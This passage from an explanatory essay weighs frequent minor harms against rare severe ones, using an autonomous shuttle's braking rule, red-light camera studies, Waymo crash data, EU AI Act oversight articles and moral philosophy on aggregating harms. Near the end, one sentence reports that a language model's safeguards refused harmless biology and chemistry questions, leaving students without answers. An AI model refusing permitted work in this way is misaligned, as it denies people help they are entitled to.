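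The global template isn't binding by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides whether to adopt all or part of it and can decline with a written explanation. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 31, 2027.

The EU's AI Act contains two provisions on fallbacks, both for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interrupt it, where appropriate and proportionate, with a stop button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require a fallback layer.

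Both articles were due to apply to many systems from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Articles 14 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone, for example in hiring, education or border control | December 2, 2027 |
| Built into a product that EU safety law already regulates | August 2, 2028 |

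The shuttle is largely exempt because Article 2(2) leaves vehicles that need EU type approval to vehicle law. Its approver in Europe must instead use the European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles.

The articles matter more for software, such as an agent that ranks job applicants. Halting that agent halfway through could leave some people rejected by a ranking it never finished. In a safe state, no rejections would go out until a person had reviewed the applications or the agent had ranked them all again.

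## Is it sound to accept frequent minor harms to avoid severe ones?

Tests can measure how many passengers the shuttle's braking rule bruises and how many pedestrians it saves from being hit. Someone still has to decide whether the tradeoff is justified, and a sensible start is to add up the harm the rule causes and the harm it prevents.

### The balance per million miles

Suppose the planner alone would cause 10 severe events, such as hitting a pedestrian, per million miles, and each does 1,000 units of harm. The braking rule responds to 9.5 of them on average and prevents 80% of the harm they would have done. It also brakes needlessly 200 times, and each of those stops does 1 unit of harm, about as much as a bruise.

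| Source of harm | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Severe events the rule misses | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 |
| Severe events the rule catches | 0 | 9.5 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 1,900 |
| Needless stops | 0 | 200 × 1 = 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,600 |

The rule prevents 7,600 units of severe harm. It stops paying when the 200 needless stops together cost that much, or 38 units each. A bruise is far below this limit, but a needless stop can also cause a rear-end crash. If a few of the stops lead to a crash as bad as hitting a pedestrian, the average cost rises quickly:

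| Needless stops that cause a serious crash | Average harm per needless stop | Total harm with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 2,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 50 | 21 | 6,600 |
| 1 in 27 | 38 | 10,000 |

For comparison, about 1 in 94 of the complaints about Hyundai's emergency braking involved a rear-end crash, as did about 1 in 14 of those about Daimler's trucks. These shares overstate the risk per activation because drivers rarely report harmless activations, and most of the crashes were probably much less severe than hitting a pedestrian. Still, if 1 in 100 activations causes a crash, crashes account for 10 of the 11 units of harm, so an operator who tracks only bruises would miss most of the harm.

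A better planner also weakens the case for the rule. If an update cuts severe events from ten to one per million miles, the rule prevents only 760 units of harm, and the break-even harm falls to 3.8 units per needless stop. At one event in ten million miles, it falls to 0.38, and the 200 bruises do more harm than the rule prevents. An unchanged trigger that suited an early planner can therefore become harmful after several good updates.

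A favorable total doesn't show that the trigger is well set, either. Suppose engineers make it so sensitive that it catches all 10 events but fires needlessly 1,200 times. The total harm is then 3,200 units, still less than a third of the 10,000 without the rule. But it is 600 more than before, because the 1,000 extra bruises prevented only 400 units of harm. Engineers can use the threshold formula *c*/(*c* + *eL*) to check whether each activation is expected to prevent more harm than it causes, while the total only compares the rule with having no rule.

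### The same trade at traffic lights

Many cities have made a similar trade with red-light cameras, which photograph cars that run red lights so the owner can be fined. Drivers stop more often when they expect a fine. This prevents right-angle crashes, in which one car hits the side of another, but it causes more rear-end crashes when the driver behind doesn't expect the stop.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) summarizes a large American study by Forrest Council and colleagues. They compared crashes at 132 camera sites in seven jurisdictions with the number they would have expected there without cameras:

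| Type of crash | Expected | Observed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angle | 1,542 | 1,163 | −379 (−25%) |
| Right-angle with a definite injury | 351 | 296 | −55 (−16%) |
| Rear-end | 2,521 | 2,896 | +375 (+15%) |
| Rear-end with a definite injury | 131 | 163 | +32 (+24%) |

The cameras caused almost as many rear-end crashes as they prevented right-angle crashes, but right-angle crashes are more severe. Without cameras, about 23% of right-angle crashes would have caused a definite injury, compared with 5% of rear-end crashes. The cost of right-angle crashes fell by $18.5 million, while the cost of rear-end crashes rose by $5.9 million. When other crashes are included, the cameras saved about $39,000 per site per year. The saving rises to $50,000 if we exclude crashes that damaged only property, which some police forces under-report.

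This trade would also have broken even if the extra rear-end crashes had cost about $49,000 each, which would have canceled the saving on right-angle crashes. Council and colleagues estimated that a rear-end crash costs about $54,000 with an injury and $11,000 without one, so about nine in ten of the extra crashes would have had to injure someone to reach that average.

An average right-angle crash cost only about 1.6 times as much as an average rear-end crash, whereas the shuttle example treats hitting a pedestrian as 1,000 times as bad as a bruise. Right-angle crashes fell by 40% in one jurisdiction and not at all in another. Savings were largest at busy intersections where right-angle crashes were common relative to rear-end ones.

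Other researchers doubt that there is a net benefit, partly because of regression to the mean. An intersection that averages 10 crashes a year will sometimes have 15, and a city that installs a camera after such a year will probably see a drop of about a third even if the camera does nothing. Council and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but a vote in Houston provided a cleaner test. In November 2010, voters banned the cameras at all 66 of the city's monitored intersections at once, regardless of each intersection's recent crash record.

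*Criminal Deterrence when There Are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2020) used 12 years of Houston police data and found no evidence that red-light cameras had reduced total crashes or injuries. A 2017 draft estimated that after the cameras were turned off, angle crashes rose by 26% and all other crashes fell by 18%. Angle crashes are about a third of the total, so the rise added about 9% to all crashes and the fall removed about 12%. The net change of about −3% was too small to distinguish from chance.

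The Houston cameras had cut angle crashes by about 21% and raised other crashes by about 22%, a shift similar to the one Council and colleagues found. The disagreement is over whether the crashes the cameras prevented were worse than the ones they caused. Morel (2020) reports in *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras* that Gallagher and Fisher found the cameras made no difference to public safety, even after accounting for the severity of injuries. The program became a net loss once they included factors such as fines and extra waiting time. However, 66 intersections are too few to rule out a modest change in deaths.

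A review of 38 studies leans toward a benefit from red light cameras. In *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, Cohn, Kakar and colleagues (2020) found 20% fewer injury crashes and 19% more rear-end crashes, with no clear effect on total crashes. But they judged only five of the studies to have a low risk of bias, and the better-controlled studies found no statistically significant drop in right-angle crashes. Cameras probably reduce injuries at intersections with many right-angle crashes, but a city can't assume the same everywhere.

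### Waymo's crashes by severity

Robotaxis are closer to the shuttle. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles through June 2026. It excludes freeways and adjusts for the parts of each city where the cars drive:

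| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The rates for severe crashes and for all injuries both fell sharply. If the cars had avoided severe crashes by having many more minor ones, the rate for all injuries should have risen, or at least fallen much less. The smallest improvement was in rear-end crashes, the kind that needless braking would cause. Waymo's cars were in 88 rear-end crashes with an injury, against an expected 169 for human drivers, a drop of 48%. Injury crashes with another vehicle at an intersection fell by 96%. Rear-end crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

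In *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) analysis, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of Waymo's crashes over 50 million driverless miles through 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

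So the data show no sign that cautious braking gets Waymo's cars hit more often than human-driven ones. The smaller improvement might mean that needless braking cancels part of the gain, or just that Waymo's software can't control the driver behind, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The comparisons also measure the whole system, including the planner, sensors, maps and remote staff. A fleet could be far safer than human drivers and still have a fallback layer that does more harm than good. To measure the layer's contribution, Waymo would have to compare the same cars with and without it, at least in simulation.

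The comparison omits some harm because Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, to match how police record human crashes. If a Waymo car brakes unnecessarily and the driver behind swerves into a cyclist, that crash isn't counted. Blocked streets aren't counted either, such as the stops in front of buses and streetcars that Tandon and colleagues list. The avoided injury crashes come to about three per million miles, so the uncounted harm would have to be about as large to cancel that benefit. That seems unlikely on an ordinary day, but outsiders don't have the figures to check.

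Injury counts make the fleet look safer for another reason. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, so there were fewer people to hurt. The absence of fatal crashes in their sample is also weak evidence of safety. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

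### "Positive risk balance" as a standard

Engineers often call a net reduction in harm a "positive risk balance". In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made this balance a condition for licensing, so the technology has to promise less harm than human driving. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020) pairs it with a second aim, avoiding unreasonable risk, and treats crash statistics as a way to confirm the balance after launch.

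The second aim is needed because a positive balance can hide a serious defect. Suppose a fleet halves deaths overall, but its cars often fail to recognize people in wheelchairs and hit them more often than human drivers do. Despite the positive balance, the risk to wheelchair users is unreasonable, especially if the developer could retrain the detector.

The balance also depends on what the fallback layer is compared with. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a fleet can beat it without being safe. A fallback layer should have to outperform both the best alternative trigger and no layer at all.

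Finally, a balance of this kind subtracts one person's bruises from another person's death. Many philosophers object to that step.

### Can many bruises outweigh a death?

Alastair Norcross defends adding up harms in *Comparing Harms* (1997), arguing that enough headaches are worse than one death. He notes that a much lower speed limit would save lives, yet few people think a government acts wrongly by allowing faster driving, which saves each driver only a little time. He also argues that one death is less bad than some large number of slightly lesser injuries, each of those is less bad than a large number of still lesser ones, and so on down to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches is worse than the death.

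On this view, only the balance of harms matters. The braking rule prevents 7,600 units of severe harm, so it is worth having as long as it causes fewer than 7,600 bruises per million miles.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon rejects adding up many people's minor harms to outweigh one person's severe harm. He tests a principle by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Each person can object only on their own behalf, so people with small complaints can't combine them. In Scanlon's example, equipment has fallen on Jones, a worker at a television station, and is giving him painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should free Jones immediately, however many people are watching.

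This view supports the rule more strongly than adding up the harms does, even though the rule bruises hundreds of people. The pedestrian is in Jones's position, and no passenger's complaint about a bruise comes close to the pedestrian's complaint about being killed. The rule would therefore be justified even if it caused 20,000 bruises. The view can count against the rule only when needless stops also cause grave harm, for example by killing the driver behind. Even then, Scanlon lets numbers decide between equally serious claims, so a rule that saves more lives than it takes is still justified.

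A strict version of this view demands too much. No single passenger's late arrival is as bad as a death, so the shuttle would have to drive very slowly everywhere, or not run at all, if that saved one life.

Alex Voorhoeve takes a middle position in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), arguing that lesser harms add up against a grave one only if they are serious enough to be relevant to it. A lesser harm is relevant if a person could permissibly avoid suffering it instead of saving a stranger from the graver one. A person may perhaps keep the use of their legs rather than save a stranger's life, but may not let the stranger die to avoid a bruise. Enough disabling injuries can therefore outweigh a death, but bruises never count against one.

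This blocks the step-by-step argument that enough headaches can outweigh a death, but it also allows a new option to reverse the ranking of two others that haven't changed. Suppose engineers can make only one improvement, and must choose between preventing many broken hips and preventing a huge number of sprained wrists. Preventing the sprains might rank higher because there are so many of them. Then somebody proposes an improvement that would prevent one death. Sprains are too minor to count against a death, so they are no longer considered, and preventing the broken hips may now be the best choice. Voorhoeve accepts this result, which some critics see as a reason to reject the theory.

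Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), agrees with Scanlon that different people's complaints can't be added together, but judges each person's complaint by their prospects beforehand. Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralyzed limb. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full protection and a 0.1% chance of death. About a thousand children will die with the riskier vaccine, but every child's prospects are better with it, so Frick thinks it can be justified to each of them. The same reasoning allows shuttles to run at a normal speed, because people can reasonably accept a tiny risk in return for convenient travel.

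Three trigger settings show where the four views disagree. Each setting prevents the same 7,600 units of severe harm, and a disabling hip fracture counts as 100 units:

| Harm from needless stops | Norcross | Scanlon, read strictly | Voorhoeve | Frick, if everyone shares both risks equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bruises | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 20,000 bruises | Object | Accept | Accept | Object |
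| 20,000 bruises and 200 disabling hip fractures | Object | Accept | Object | Object |

Frick's view matches Norcross's here because, with equal sharing, each person's expected harm is the total divided by the population. Designers can mostly avoid the dispute by keeping their systems to the cases in the top row, where the trade is acceptable on all four views.

### When the benefit goes to other people

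Norcross's total is the same whether 200 people get one bruise each or one person gets all 200. Frick's view is the most sensitive to how the harm is spread. Suppose the shuttles serve a town of 100,000 people. Everyone walks near the shuttles, and 10,000 people also ride them. Per million miles, the braking rule lowers each person's expected harm by 7,600/100,000, or 0.076 units, while the needless stops raise each rider's expected harm by 200/10,000, or 0.02 units. The riders gain more than they lose, so they have little to complain about.

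Now suppose that all 200 needless stops happen outside a care home, where a hedge confuses the sensors, and that each stop bruises one of its 50 residents. The total harm is still 2,600 units, but each resident now suffers four bruises on average, or 4 units, in return for the same 0.076 units of protection. By Frick's measure, a resident's complaint about the rule is about 50 times as strong as any pedestrian's complaint about removing it, because each pedestrian bears only a small share of the danger.

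If prospects were the only test, the town would have to switch the rule off and accept the equivalent of seven or eight more severe collisions per million miles. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to rely on prospects alone. Frick allows that total welfare also matters and can outweigh such a complaint. The residents still have a real grievance, but the town can keep the rule and address the grievance by trimming the hedge or having the shuttle slow down before it reaches the home.

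It also matters who created the danger. A passenger with a bruised knee benefits from the trip that made the braking rule necessary, while a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind the stopped shuttle does not. The German commission wrote that those who generate mobility risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". It was writing about unavoidable accidents, but the principle applies just as well to blocked streets. The patient's harm may also be grave, in which case Scanlon and Voorhoeve would give it full weight.

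Red-light cameras spread their harm more evenly. Morel reports that crashes involving red-light running killed 846 people in the United States in 2018, and that half of them were pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles. A driver who risks a rear-end crash at a camera therefore also gets some protection from people who run red lights. But Houston collected about $44 million in fines from its cameras, so the city had a financial reason to keep them. Robotaxi companies have a different conflict of interest, because a needless stop may spare them a crash while other people have to deal with the blocked street.

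With language models, the minor harms can fall mainly on people who study particular subjects. When Fable 5's safeguards blocked harmless biology and chemistry questions, students of those subjects went without answers, while everyone shared the protection. Exempting vetted users helps laboratories, but not a student working alone.

### When the trade is sound

Accepting frequent minor harms to avoid severe ones is sound if the minor harms stay minor, severe harm actually decreases, the burden is shared fairly, and no better design avoids both kinds of harm.

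Engineers can check fairly quickly whether the minor harms stay minor. If about 80 needless stops occur without a serious crash, the 3/*n* bound gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 27 cause one, which is the break-even rate in the shuttle example. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 stops without a serious crash. The operator should set a limit on serious injuries as well as on average harm, because Scanlon's and Voorhoeve's support for the trade-off depends on needless stops not causing serious injuries.

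**The reduction in severe harm** is harder to establish, as the dispute over cameras shows. If the operator tightens the trigger on a route after a bad month, the next month will probably be better even without the change. The operator would learn more by randomly assigning two reasonable settings to shuttles on the same routes and comparing the results. It would still need staged emergencies to test the rarest severe events.

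Fairness doesn't require equal harm to everyone, but the operator should record who is harmed by needless activations, including people outside the vehicle. People who bear much of the harm and get little of the benefit should have a say in how the trigger is set and be compensated when the fallback injures them.

**A better design** can make a favorable trade unacceptable, because there is no good reason to impose a harm that engineers could cheaply avoid. Automatic emergency braking in the following car can prevent some of the rear-end crashes that cameras cause. Hu and Cicchino (2025), in *Impact of automatic emergency braking on the benefits of red-light safety cameras*, calculated the effect from crash data in 19 states and 35 earlier camera studies:

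| Effect of cameras on | If no vehicles have automatic braking | If all vehicles have it |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | +21% | +13.5% |
| Rear-end crashes with an injury | +10% | +5.9% |
| All crashes | −7% | −9.7% |
| All crashes with an injury | −19% | −20.2% |

Automatic braking reduces the rear-end crash risk associated with red light cameras, but it does not eliminate the trade-off, and IIHS does not expect nearly all vehicles to have it until 2045 (*Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras*, 2025). Cities can change intersections much sooner. In an IIHS study in Philadelphia, longer yellow lights cut red light violations by 36%, and adding cameras cut the remaining violations by 96%. Gallagher recommends redesigning intersections, for example as roundabouts, rather than relying so heavily on cameras.

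The shuttle's engineers could similarly provide seats and belts for every passenger. If that cut the harm of a needless stop from 1 unit to 0.1, the total would fall from 2,600 to 2,420 without any loss of protection. A lower speed limit that halved the number of severe events would alone cut the total to 1,400, before counting the passengers' lost time. An operator who could lower the limit with little downside can't justify the extra 1,200 units of harm by pointing out that 2,600 is less than 10,000.
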